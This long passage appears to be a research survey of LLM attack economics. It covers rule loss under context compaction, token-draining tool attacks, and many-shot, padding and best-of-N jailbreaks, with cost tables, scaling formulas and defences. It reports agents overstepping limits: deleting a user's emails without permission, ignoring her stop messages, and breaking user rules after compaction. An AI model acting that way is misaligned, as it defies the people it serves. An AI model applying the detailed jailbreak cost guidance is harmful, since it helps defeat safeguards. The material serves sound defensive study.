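An agent that works for hours can't stop with an error whenever its window fills, so most agents use compaction, in which the model itself usually writes a summary of the earlier conversation. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever the summary leaves out doesn't reach the model in later steps. An agent can reread its files to recover facts about its work, but a rule that a user typed into the conversation may exist nowhere else.

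Chen measured what happens when such a rule disappears. Chen gave an agent a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, had it work through a series of harmless tasks, and then made a request that would break the rule. Across seven models and nine rules, no agent broke a rule that was still in the window. After one compaction, agents broke the rules in 30% of trials, ranging from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5. Without any rule, agents took the actions the rules would have forbidden 47% of the time, so compaction removed about two thirds of the rules' effect.

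Compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in a protected system message, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user. Violations of company policies, such as a spending limit, rose by 50 points, while violations of general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database, rose by only 6, because models have learned in training to refuse such requests. Training can therefore protect norms that apply everywhere, but a model can't recover a particular company's rule from its training once that rule has left the window.

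The 30% figure is high for a single compaction because Chen's summaries were very short. In a separate test, agents broke the rules 7% of the time with summaries of up to 300 words and 28% of the time with a limit of 15 words. Repeated compaction raises the violation rate, which reached 78% after four rounds. Chen also showed that an outsider who controls only some of the text an agent reads can make a rule more likely to disappear, even with models that otherwise keep it.

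Estimates of how many instructions survive summarization differ widely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into conversations of about 100,000 tokens and found that summaries kept 17% of them on average. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that summaries of 44 real coding sessions kept 81% of users' instructions.

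Much of the difference comes from what the studies counted. Wang and colleagues studied side constraints, which limit how an agent does a task without being part of its goal, and tested mostly small or open models. In the coding sessions, more than a third of the instructions described features to build. Summaries lost only 6% of those, but 37% of the instructions about what the agent should not do or touch. An overall retention rate can therefore hide heavy losses among the instructions that matter most for safety.

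Salle and colleagues also gave frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7. But the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first summary, so the lost rules can't explain why they started.

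A longer window makes compaction less frequent, but each summary then has to cover more text. When Salle and colleagues raised the trigger from 160,000 tokens to 380,000, the GPT models averaged between 15 and 28 compactions per run before the change and two or fewer after it. Wang and colleagues found that as the history grew from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, summaries stayed about the same length and the share of instructions they kept fell from at best about 90%. Tasks that now fit in one window benefit because they need no compaction. For tasks that still need it, the net effect is unknown, because neither group tested summaries of histories close to a million tokens long.

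Compaction can also happen early even when the window is large. Most agent software waits until the window is 90 to 95% full, but Chen cites reports of agents compacting at only 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. An outsider trying to trigger compaction with bulky documents would need up to 900,000 tokens if the agent waits, but only a few web pages if it compacts early.

### The OpenClaw accident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. The agent started deleting emails anyway and ignored her messages telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. Goldman (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it reportedly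 attempted to delete emails.

Yue explained that the workflow had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary lost her instruction (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Nobody attacked her. The explanation is her own account, and she wasn't certain of all of it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive and thought she might have missed some.

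Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could cause such an accident. They gave an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox and a similar instruction, and repeated the task 100 times. The agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions overall, and in most of these the agent still deleted nothing without permission. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent deleted emails without permission in only 13 sessions.

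Preventing this kind of loss is cheap. Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, stores the rules outside the summary and adds them back word for word after every compaction. It reduced violations to zero in all seven models, and in a separate test agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens, which costs less than a twentieth of a cent each time Claude Fable 5.2 processes it. Wang and colleagues' similar method kept over 90% of instructions. Pinning can still fail if someone posing as the operator withdraws the rule in a later message. In Chen's tests, such messages caused violations in 17% of trials, or 10% when the pinned text included a statement that nothing in the conversation could override it.

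### Running up the victim's bill

Some attackers may want only to waste the victim's tokens. Schulhoff and colleagues listed this as a motive in 2023, although their competition didn't test it. Early methods got a model to write one very long answer, so the maximum answer length limited the damage. An agent that calls tools repeatedly has no such limit on the task as a whole.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who controls a tool the agent uses. The tool holds back its result and leads the agent through a series of unnecessary calls that each require a lot of text. It then returns the correct result, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. The researchers tested six models on two sets of tool-use tasks, ToolBench and BFCL.

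| Model and test | Normal output tokens per task | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 times |
| Seed 32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 times |

The first and last rows show the largest and smallest increases in the study. The increases differ mainly because the models used different numbers of tokens in normal runs. Under attack, every model generated between about 57,000 and 90,000 tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price, those tokens would cost $2.29 to $3.61 per task. The agents still completed the task in 76 to 96% of cases after making the unnecessary calls.

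Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560. The attacked tasks also took up so much memory that a harmless task running on the same hardware slowed to about half its normal speed. Zhou and colleagues used a simulator with simple tasks that each needed one tool, so the multipliers may differ for real agents, whose normal tasks are often much longer. *Clawdrain* (2026) extends this line of work to OpenClaw agents.

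Longer windows can make these attacks more expensive for the victim, because an agent rereads its history at every step and the window limits how long that history can get. Suppose a hostile tool adds 10,000 tokens at each of 100 steps. An agent with a million-token window reads 50.5 million tokens in total, which costs $404 on Claude Fable 5.2 without caching. An agent with a 128,000-token window has to compact its history about every 12 steps, so the same 100 steps cost about $52, excluding the summaries. With caching, the costs fall to about $20 and $11.

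The attacker pays almost none of this, but he doesn't receive the money either. He needs a reason other than money to attack, such as harming a competitor, and he has to get people to connect their agents to his tool. The economic models would therefore predict few such attacks by people who only want money, even though each one costs the attacker little.

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, models asked to check their own behaviour and separate guard models that reviewed the whole run flagged the attack less than 3% of the time, because nothing in the text was harmful. Limits on tokens or tool calls didn't stop the attack, which used up most of what they allowed, but they do cap the loss. With a limit of 20,000 output tokens per session, the victim would pay at most 80 cents for output on Claude Fable 5.2, though the limit would also cut off legitimate tasks that need more.

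## Experiments with many harmful examples in one prompt

The size of the window largely fixes the price of an overflow attack, but only experiments can show how many examples many-shot prompting needs.

### The original experiments

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts with up to 256 examples of an assistant complying with requests it should refuse. A model without safety training wrote the examples. The researchers shuffled them, formatted them as an earlier conversation, added the request they wanted answered, and sent everything as one prompt. Most tests used Claude 2.0, a model from 2023.

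"Many-shot Jailbreaking" reports that the attack failed completely with 5 harmful examples in the prompt and succeeded consistently with 256. This summary best fits the paper's easier tests. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than 90% of the time after 256 examples of insults. After about 128 examples, all five models in the study (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) almost always gave psychopathic answers to yes-or-no personality questions. Claude 2.0 complied less often with requests involving violence, deception, discrimination or illegal goods. It complied with at most 0.4% of these after 4 examples, and with 39 to 73%, depending on the category, after 205. The longest of these prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the success rate was still rising at that length.

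That is about 340 tokens per example. From this length and Claude Fable 5.2's current input price of $8 per million tokens, the table estimates what the attack would cost if that model were as easy to break as Claude 2.0.

| Examples | Tokens | Success, all four categories | Success, deception only | Cost per success, deception only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,400 | 0–0.4% | 0.4% | $2.80 |
| 16 | 5,500 | 0–5.9% | 5.9% | $0.75 |
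| 32 | 10,900 | 3.9–18.4% | 18.4% | $0.48 |
| 64 | 21,900 | 13.7–36.7% | 36.7% | $0.48 |
| 128 | 43,700 | 28.9–64.5% | 51.2% | $0.68 |
| 205 | 70,000 | 39.1–72.7% | 72.7% | $0.77 |

The longest prompt works most often, but some shorter prompts use fewer tokens per success. An attacker who can retry freely, with a fresh set of examples each time, uses the fewest tokens with 32 to 64 examples per prompt. An attacker who fears detection may prefer 205 examples, which take 1.4 attempts on average instead of 2.7 or more. A 4,000-token window holds only about 12 examples of this length, too few for the attack to work more than occasionally. A million-token window holds about 2,900, far more than the attack needed against Claude 2.0.

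Preparing the attack takes little work. For a separate test on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the team took all its examples from data that other researchers had released. With 128 of these examples, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of requests, compared with 2% for the best of the other methods tested on it. The examples don't have to come from the same category as the request. Claude 2.0 answered questions about deception about as often when the examples came from all the other categories as when they came from deception itself, although in most categories such a mismatch lowered the success rate. Examples from discrimination alone did not work. An attacker can therefore reuse a varied set of examples for many purposes instead of preparing a new set for each.

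The basic attack needs a developer's interface because the ChatGPT and Claude apps don't let users insert an invented conversation history. A subscriber paying a flat fee therefore can't use the attack in its simplest form. However, the format matters less than this restriction suggests. When the researchers translated the speaker labels, swapped them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", the model learned from the examples at the same speed.

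### The power law

Anil and colleagues also measured how likely the model was to produce a particular harmful answer. They used the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that answer's probability, so a lower loss means a more likely answer. The loss changes measurably even when the attack almost never succeeds. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

L(n) = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples. C sets how high the loss starts, α sets how fast it falls as n grows, and K is a floor the loss can't fall below, however many examples are added. If K is zero, the relation is a straight line with slope −α on a graph with both axes logarithmic.

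A version of Claude 2.0 without safety training followed the same law when it learned from examples of harmless tasks, including trivia, logic puzzles and common-sense questions. This suggests that many-shot prompting relies on the same ability as legitimate learning from examples. If so, the weakness will be hard to remove without damaging that ability. Larger models needed fewer harmful examples because they learned faster from them, as they often do from harmless ones.

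*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a different formula by treating the model as a Bayesian learner that updates its probabilities with each example. This formula fits the data about as accurately as the earlier one, and it also predicts when enough examples will bring back behaviour that safety training had suppressed.

The power law gives the number of examples an attack needs. Suppose the attack works once the loss has fallen to a target T. Setting L(n) equal to T and subtracting K gives

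C × n^(−α) = T − K

Dividing by C and solving for n gives

n* = (C / (T − K))^(1/α)

Some finite number of examples is always enough if T is above K, provided they fit in the context window, but no number is enough if T is at or below K.

### Training as a price rise

Ordinary safety training raised C but did not reduce α. Anil and colleagues then trained models specifically to answer harmlessly after up to 10 harmful examples, first by showing them good answers and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. They tested the models trained with the first method on up to 30 examples. Both methods again raised C and left α almost unchanged.

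Replacing C with k × C in the formula for n* multiplies the number of examples by k^(1/α), so the smaller α is, the more examples the attacker needs to offset a given rise in C. In Anil and colleagues' plot for malicious requests, the loss stays between roughly 400 and 560 as the number of examples goes from 1 to 64, so α can't be much above 0.1 if K is zero. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, measured the slope on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On one set of harmful questions, the logarithm of the loss fell by 0.022 with each doubling of the examples. They don't specify the base of the logarithm, but α would be about 0.07 with base-10 logarithms and about 0.03 with natural ones.

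The next table uses α = 0.07 and K = 0 and starts from an attack that needs 205 examples. It again uses Claude Fable 5.2's prices.

| Rise in C | Examples needed | Tokens | Input cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 205 | 70,000 | $0.56 |
| 10% | 800 | 273,000 | $2.19 |
| 20% | 2,770 | 947,000 | $7.57 |
| 100% | 4.1 million | 1.4 billion | $11,200 |

Ackerman and Panickssery's own training raised the logarithm of C by about 0.05 on the same questions. At a slope of 0.022 per doubling, an attacker would have to double the number of examples another 0.05 / 0.022 = 2.3 times to offset this increase, which means using 4.8 times as many examples, whatever the base of the logarithm. An attack of 70,000 tokens would grow to about 336,000, and its cost would rise from $0.56 to $2.69.

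Training that only raises C therefore makes the attack more expensive, but a larger window can make it feasible again. A 10% rise in C would stop this attacker on a model with a 128,000-token window, because the attack would need 273,000 tokens. On a model with a million-token window, those tokens fit and cost about $2. After a 20% rise, the attack needs 947,000 tokens, which still just fit. With caching, each further question after those same tokens costs 19 cents, which is less than the full price of 70,000 tokens.

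But the number of tokens an attack needs rises very steeply with C when α is this small. If C doubled, the attack would need 1.4 billion tokens, which no current window can hold. Anil and colleagues accept that raising C might be enough for models with limited windows, but they worry that an attacker can lower it again by adding another jailbreak to the prompt. In their tests, one such addition raised the success rate at every length. With α = 0.07, an added jailbreak that lowers C by 17% cancels a 20% rise and brings the attack back to 70,000 tokens.

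How many more examples are needed when C rises also depends on the task. The loss fell far more steeply on yes-or-no personality questions than on malicious requests. If α were 1, as in a simplified mathematical model that Anil and colleagues analyse, doubling C would only double the number of examples needed.

### Can training change α?

Ackerman and Panickssery made Llama 3.1 8B more resistant to many-shot attacks by training it on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply. After this training, as examples were added to the prompt, the loss fell more slowly on one of their four test sets and no longer fell on the other three. With 48 examples in the prompt, the share of acceptable replies rose from about 55% to 98% on one set of harmful questions, and from 3 or 4% to at least 97% on a test of insults. The model also refused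 fewer harmless requests than before, but both language models used as judges preferred the original model's replies in ordinary conversation.

They attribute the difference from the earlier result to their training data, in which half of the attacks used invented speaker labels. Providers can strip the genuine labels from a user's text, which forces attackers to invent their own, so the model had to learn to resist those too.

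Another difference, which may matter more, is that Anil and colleagues tested on more examples than they used in training. They trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 examples, or 65 for insults, and tested on at most 48, so their model may have learned to resist attacks of the lengths it had seen. On the test set where the loss still fell, they projected that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens.

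They considered an attack of about 32,000 tokens safely out of reach because it was four times the length of the model's window, which they gave as 8,192 tokens. But in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. If the projection is right, a prompt of that length could hold the attack four times over, and 32,000 tokens cost only 26 cents even on Claude Fable 5.2. A defence tested only on short prompts can become ineffective when the developer enlarges the window.

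### Text added to the prompt

Adding a short warning worked better in one test by Anil and colleagues. They put a paragraph before the attack telling Claude 2.0 that the question might be a trick, and a one-sentence reminder after it. With 205 harmful examples in between, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%. Adding 20 examples of refusals at the start instead lowered it only to 54%.

The paper's main text says that all the requests concerned deception, but an appendix says that the researchers chose 256 questions from all the categories. The appendix is probably right, because 61% is close to the average for the four categories in the main experiment (59%) and well below the rate for deception (73%).

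The warning and reminder add about 100 tokens, which cost less than a tenth of a cent on Claude Fable 5.2. At that model's price, they would raise the attacker's cost per success from $0.92 to $28. Few defences raise an attacker's costs so much for so little money, but the researchers did not test how the warning affected ordinary use, and their attacker did not try to get round it. The provider would also have to add the text itself, because someone who attacks through the developer's interface writes the whole prompt and would leave out any warning that an application's developer might include.

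*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) may explain why refusals at the start did so little. Its defence, SafeEnd, adds one harmful request and a refusal to the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, placing this pair after the attacker's request cut the success rate of many-shot prompting from 63.5% to 4.2%. Placing it in the middle of the examples cut the rate only to 42.5%, and placing it at the start only to 58%. SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds to the response time and barely changed scores on ordinary tasks.

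Chen and colleagues designed the defense after looking at the internal activity of two small models as the number of harmful examples rose from 1 to 16. With one example, the models represented a harmful request much as they did other harmful requests. Each time the number of examples doubled, the representation moved closer to those of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues argue that the examples act like a temporary round of harmful training, which one refusal just before the answer can counteract. Their mathematical argument is approximate and assumes that each example has a small effect.

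### Length or content

All these explanations assume that the model learns from what the examples contain. Kim and colleagues tested this assumption on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models. They put up to 128,000 tokens of other text before each of 50 clearly harmful requests and repeated each test five times with the examples in a different order. GPT-4o judged the replies.

One experiment separated the effect of length from that of the number of examples by filling the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 question-and-answer pairs. Attack success depended mainly on the number of tokens. The number of pairs affected only the length at which success began to decline.

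They then varied the content. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, as did one pair repeated hundreds of times. On the Llama models, the harmless questions and answers worked better. Continuous prose and meaningless placeholder text also worked, in several cases better than the harmful pairs.

These results conflict with the pattern-learning explanation in three ways. If the model were copying the assistant in the examples, harmless answers should not make it comply with harmful requests, more examples should help even when the total length stays the same, and success should keep rising as the prompt grows. Kim and colleagues instead found that success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, declined, and rose again near the maximum length.

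The set-up may be part of the explanation. Most of these tests began by telling the model to play a secret role, which is itself a jailbreak. With a harmless instruction, the models resisted at most lengths and weakened mainly near the maximum. Anil and colleagues also fitted their law to the probability of particular answers, whereas Kim and colleagues counted successful attacks. The harmful examples differed too. Kim and colleagues took theirs from public datasets, and they suggest that examples unlike anything the model has seen may work better.

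A further test suggests that both explanations are partly right. Before Llama 3.1 8B had safety training, harmful examples made it more likely to comply with harmful requests and harmless ones did not, as pattern learning predicts. After Meta's safety training, harmful examples were less effective at getting it to comply, and harmless ones were more effective. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 specifically against many-shot prompting. That training may have weakened the model's response to harmful patterns but left, or even created, a separate weakness to long prompts of any kind.

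The second weakness is easier for an attacker to exploit, because harmless text takes almost no effort to collect and a filter that looks for harmful examples will not flag it. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, also raised attack success rates with harmless padding alone.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Many-shot prompting works much less often on newer commercial models than it did on Claude 2.0. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) tested it on o1-preview and o1-mini, the first OpenAI models to reason at length before answering. The attack succeeded on less than 5% of harmful requests, even though OpenAI had not trained these models to resist it. Rephrasing the requests in the past tense raised the rate to as much as 25%.

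They also used the attack to make the models give wrong answers to arithmetic problems. More examples made the attack stronger, but for a given number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the models spent longer reasoning. More reasoning didn't clearly reduce the attack's success with the harmful requests. The researchers attribute this to requests for which it was debatable whether an answer would break the rules.

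Chen and colleagues report attack success rates on HarmBench of 10.2% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro without their defence, SafeEnd. They say these prompts contained 32 examples, but that number is uncertain because the paper gives their figures for two open models at other prompt lengths. The rates were 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3 with 256 examples. SafeEnd reduced all four rates to below 5%.

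These studies are only roughly comparable because each used its own requests and its own judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the judge can matter. Attacks that translated requests into less common languages scored 96% when a program looked for keywords, but the same attacks scored 2.7% when a language model assessed the replies.

Attackers also have more effective options than many-shot prompting. Chen and colleagues tested the same commercial models against two attacks that work over several turns of conversation: Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates, and X-Teaming, in which other language models adapt the attack as they go. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, these attacks succeeded 36 to 100% of the time, compared with about 10% for many-shot prompting. As long as they work, making many-shot prompting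 more expensive will mostly lead attackers to switch. SafeEnd is useful beyond many-shot prompting, because it also cut the success rate of both conversational attacks to zero in these tests.

Whether many-shot prompting still works on the leading models of late 2026 remains uncertain, because direct measurements stop at models from 2025 and tests of newer models cover other jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that a systematic search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Resistance can also decline between versions. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), single persuasive prompts succeeded 0.4% of the time on Claude Fable 5 and 7.6% of the time on its successor, Fable 5.1. Many-shot prompting alone therefore probably fails most of the time on the best-defended models, but there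 is less reason to expect this of the others.

The effect of the longest prompts is also unknown. Anil and colleagues stopped at about 70,000 tokens and Kim and colleagues at 128,000, roughly an eighth of a current million-token window. If the power law still holds with α = 0.07 and K = 0, going from 256 examples to the 2,900 that fit in a million tokens would lower the loss by another 16%. That would be enough to break a model already close to the target loss, but would make little difference to one whose training had doubled C.

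## Experiments with a harmful request inside long harmless text

Kim and colleagues' tests suggested that padding can make some models easier to attack, even without any harmful examples. But each padded attempt costs more than a plain one, so padding is worthwhile only if it raises the success rate enough to offset the extra cost.

### Refusing less and helping more

Shah and colleagues put each of 80 HarmBench requests before harmless passages on the same subject, which Llama 3.1 8B had written. They measured the non-refusal rate, which is the share of answers that don't begin with a stock refusal phrase, and the attack success rate, which is the share that a classifier judges to fulfill the request. The two rates can diverge because a long prompt may also make a model less capable. If a model loses track of the request and writes about something else, its answer counts as a non-refusal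 but is useless to the attacker.

The table shows attack success rates, with two other jailbreaks for comparison. In PAIR, a language model keeps rewriting the request until it works.

| Model | Plain request | Padding | Many-shot | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% | 34.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% | 41.3% |
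| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 50.0% | 15.3% |

Padding more than doubled the success rate on Llama but added only six percentage points on Gemini, or about five requests out of 80. As the prompts grew longer, Mistral refused less often, but its answers became less useful, so the success rate fell slightly.

The comparison with other attacks is weak. PAIR did worse than the plain request on three of the four models, probably because each model had to write the attacks against itself and small models are bad at this. On Gemini, the only commercial model tested, many-shot prompting worked far better than padding.

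### Position and relevance

The attack's success depends on where the harmful request appears in the prompt. Shah and colleagues moved the request from the start towards the end of 20,000-token prompts. On Llama, both the non-refusal rate and the success rate fell steadily as the request moved later. On Qwen, a request near the middle produced the fewest refusals but also the fewest harmful answers, apparently because the model overlooked it. Against a web-browsing agent running on GPT-4o, the attack also worked best when the request came first.

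One explanation they offer is that safety training mostly shows models refusals that come right after a harmful request, so a request followed by thousands of other tokens is unfamiliar. They recommend that applications place the user's request after any long document. This costs nothing, but it can't stop someone who writes the whole prompt through the developer's interface.

Padding also had much more effect on Llama when it consisted of passages about the subject of the request than when it was web-page code on unrelated subjects. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with a benchmark of 1,543 cases. Each case pairs web documents, averaging 5,424 words, with a request that a human worker wrote to draw out an unsafe answer. Of 16 models, only the two from the Claude 3.5 family gave safe answers in more than 55% of cases. Adding the documents lowered the share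 of safe answers from 89.9% to 77.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 73.7% to 40.4% for GPT-4o, and from 74.2% to 13.4% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The scoring exaggerates these drops. A case without documents needs one safe answer to count as safe, but a case with documents needs two, one with the request before the documents and one with it after them. If Llama's two answers were independent, a score of 13.4% would mean that each was safe about 37% of the time, which is still only half the rate without documents.

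Lu and colleagues also varied the length of the documents, keeping the most relevant paragraphs first. The Llama models became less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o's safety dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed, so an attacker would gain little by adding more than one relevant page. However, the workers found the documents by searching for terms such as "money laundering", so some may have supplied harmful material rather than just harmless padding.

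### More tries instead of longer prompts

An attacker can also use tokens on more attempts. In best-of-N sampling, the attacker sends up to N variations of a request and stops at the first that works. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested variations made by scrambling letters, changing capitals and altering characters at random. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of 159 plain requests. At least one variation worked for 41% of the requests when each had 100 variations, and for 78% when each had 10,000. With 10,000 variations, GPT-4o reached 89%. A prompt that had worked once worked again only 15 to 46% of the time, depending on the model, so the method relies heavily on chance.

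Shah and colleagues compared the two ways of spending a fixed budget of B tokens. If the request takes P tokens and the padding L, the attacker can afford

N = B / (P + L)

tries. The chance of at least one success takes the same form as in Ebel and Mitra's model, with p for the success rate of a single try:

1 − (1 − p)^N

They set P at 100. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, an attacker who uses no padding gets 100 tries, and one who adds 1,000 tokens of padding gets about 9. When p is small, the chance of success is close to N × p, so the padding pays only if it raises p about elevenfold. The exact break-even point is

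p(padded) = 1 − (1 − p(plain))^11

A request that works 1% of the time without padding would have to work 10.5% of the time with it, and one that works 5% of the time would have to reach 43%.

Shah and colleagues found that padding a harmful request with harmless text worked better than making more tries with shorter prompts at every token budget they tested. The best prompt length was 1,000 tokens for a budget of 10,000, and 10,000 tokens for a budget of 50,000. At the larger budget, this leaves the attacker about five tries instead of 500. If all requests were equally likely to succeed, more tries would work better, because the largest rise in success rate from padding was only 2.5-fold, from 23.7% to 58.8%.

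Padding can work better than repeating unpadded requests because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose that, without padding, four requests out of ten succeed 60% of the time and the other six never do. The average success rate is 24%, but even 100 tries per request break only the first four, usually within the first few. If padding leaves those four unchanged and gives the other six a 20% chance, the average rises only to 36%, but nine tries per request are enough to break 92% of all requests on average.

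Other work confirms that requests differ this much. Hughes and colleagues found that the order of difficulty among requests is fairly similar across most models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two defences on Gemma 2 9B. SAGE, which has the model assess a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of tries, but 12 of 100 requests got through at least once in 100 tries. A separate guard model stopped only 95.6% of tries, yet just 10 requests got through. If the guard model's failures had been spread evenly across the requests, nearly all of the requests would have got through.

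Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, put this into a formula. They assume that p varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests still unbroken after N tries is then approximately

U(N) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

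where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The more requests have a p close to zero, the smaller α is. With α = 0.4, doubling the number of tries breaks 24% of the remaining requests. With α = 0.1, it breaks only 7%. An attack's success on the first try therefore says little about its success after many. On GPT-4.1 mini, random character changes started out behind a more sophisticated attack and overtook it by the fifteenth try.

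Biroli disputes the shape of this curve in *Escaping Alignment* (2026). In his model, fewer requests have a p extremely close to zero, so each doubling breaks a larger share of the remaining requests than the one before. The model correctly predicted results at 10,000 tries from data on the first 100. If he is right, short prompts and many tries become more attractive as the budget grows, the opposite of what Shah and colleagues concluded.

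### Whether padding is the better buy

Shah and colleagues' analysis favours padding because they estimated each request's p from 100 runs, while a budget of 50,000 tokens allows 500 tries without padding. A request that works once in 200 tries on average has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 500. It also has a 61% chance of failing in all 100 runs, and the formula then treats it as impossible. The long padded prompts need only about five tries, so the problem hardly affects them. Hughes and colleagues describe the same bias in some of their own estimates.

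Their formula also describes an attacker who sends the same plain request repeatedly, which is a poor way to use many tries. Hughes and colleagues found that, on Gemini 1.5 Pro, sending 500 variations of a request succeeded on 3.5 times as many requests as sending the same prompt 500 times. With 100 short variations per request, Zhang and colleagues succeeded on 89% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, 92% on Qwen 2.5 7B and 62% on Gemma 2 9B. That takes roughly 10,000 tokens per request, or somewhat more because scrambled words use more tokens. Zhang and colleagues used different requests and a different judge, but their success rates on Llama and Qwen left little room for padding to improve them.

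Padding looks better at real prices than in the formula, however, because the formula counts only input. The attacker also pays for the answers, which cost five times as much per token as input on Claude Fable 5.2. The table assumes an average answer of 200 tokens.

| Padding (tokens) | Input per try | Input and answer | Compared with a plain try |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 cents | 0.88 cents | 1 |
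| 1,000 | 0.88 cents | 1.68 cents | 1.9 times |
| 10,000 | 8.08 cents | 8.88 cents | 10.1 times |
| 10,000, cached | 0.20 cents | 1.00 cents | 1.1 times |

When the cost of the answers is included, 1,000 tokens of padding has to raise a small p only about twofold, rather than elevenfold, to justify its cost. The required increase is even smaller for models that reason before answering, since the reasoning counts as output.

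Caching removes almost all of the extra cost, but only for an attacker who resends an identical prompt in the hope of a different answer. An attacker who changes the harmful request can't reuse the cached padding, because caching requires prompts to begin the same way and padding works best when the request comes first.

Shah and colleagues leave out the cost of writing the padding. Writing 10,000 tokens of it with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost 40 cents, several times the price of one attempt. The omission matters little, though, because a small open model like the one they used could write it for almost nothing.

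Longer prompts also lower the risk of detection because the attacker needs fewer attempts. If each try has a 1% chance of being detected, the chance of being detected at least once is 63% over 100 tries and about 9% over nine. In one experiment, Hughes and colleagues put 100 harmful examples in front of each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and varied the whole prompt at random. They needed 218 tries to reach the success rate that had taken 6,000 tries without the examples.

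If each example took 340 tokens, as in the original many-shot experiments, the 218 long prompts used about 12 times as many input tokens as the 6,000 short ones. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, again with 200-token answers, the full set of tries for one request would cost about $61 with the examples and $53 without them. With the examples, the provider would have 28 times fewer chances to notice the attack. Caching wouldn't lower the cost, because the examples changed with every try.

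Padding is therefore useful for requests that never succeed without it, and for attackers who can't risk many failures. The claim that padding always works better than retrying is based on tests of three small open models and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which compared it with a weak form of retrying.

### Padding in agents

Agents build up long histories during ordinary work, so length might weaken their refusals without any attack. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful and harmless tasks for agents with simulated tools. Across the four models they tested, refusals became more frequent in some and less frequent in others.

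| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Rose from about 5% to 40% | Success on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Success on harmless tasks fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the window's limit | Fell by about 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable at the lengths tested |

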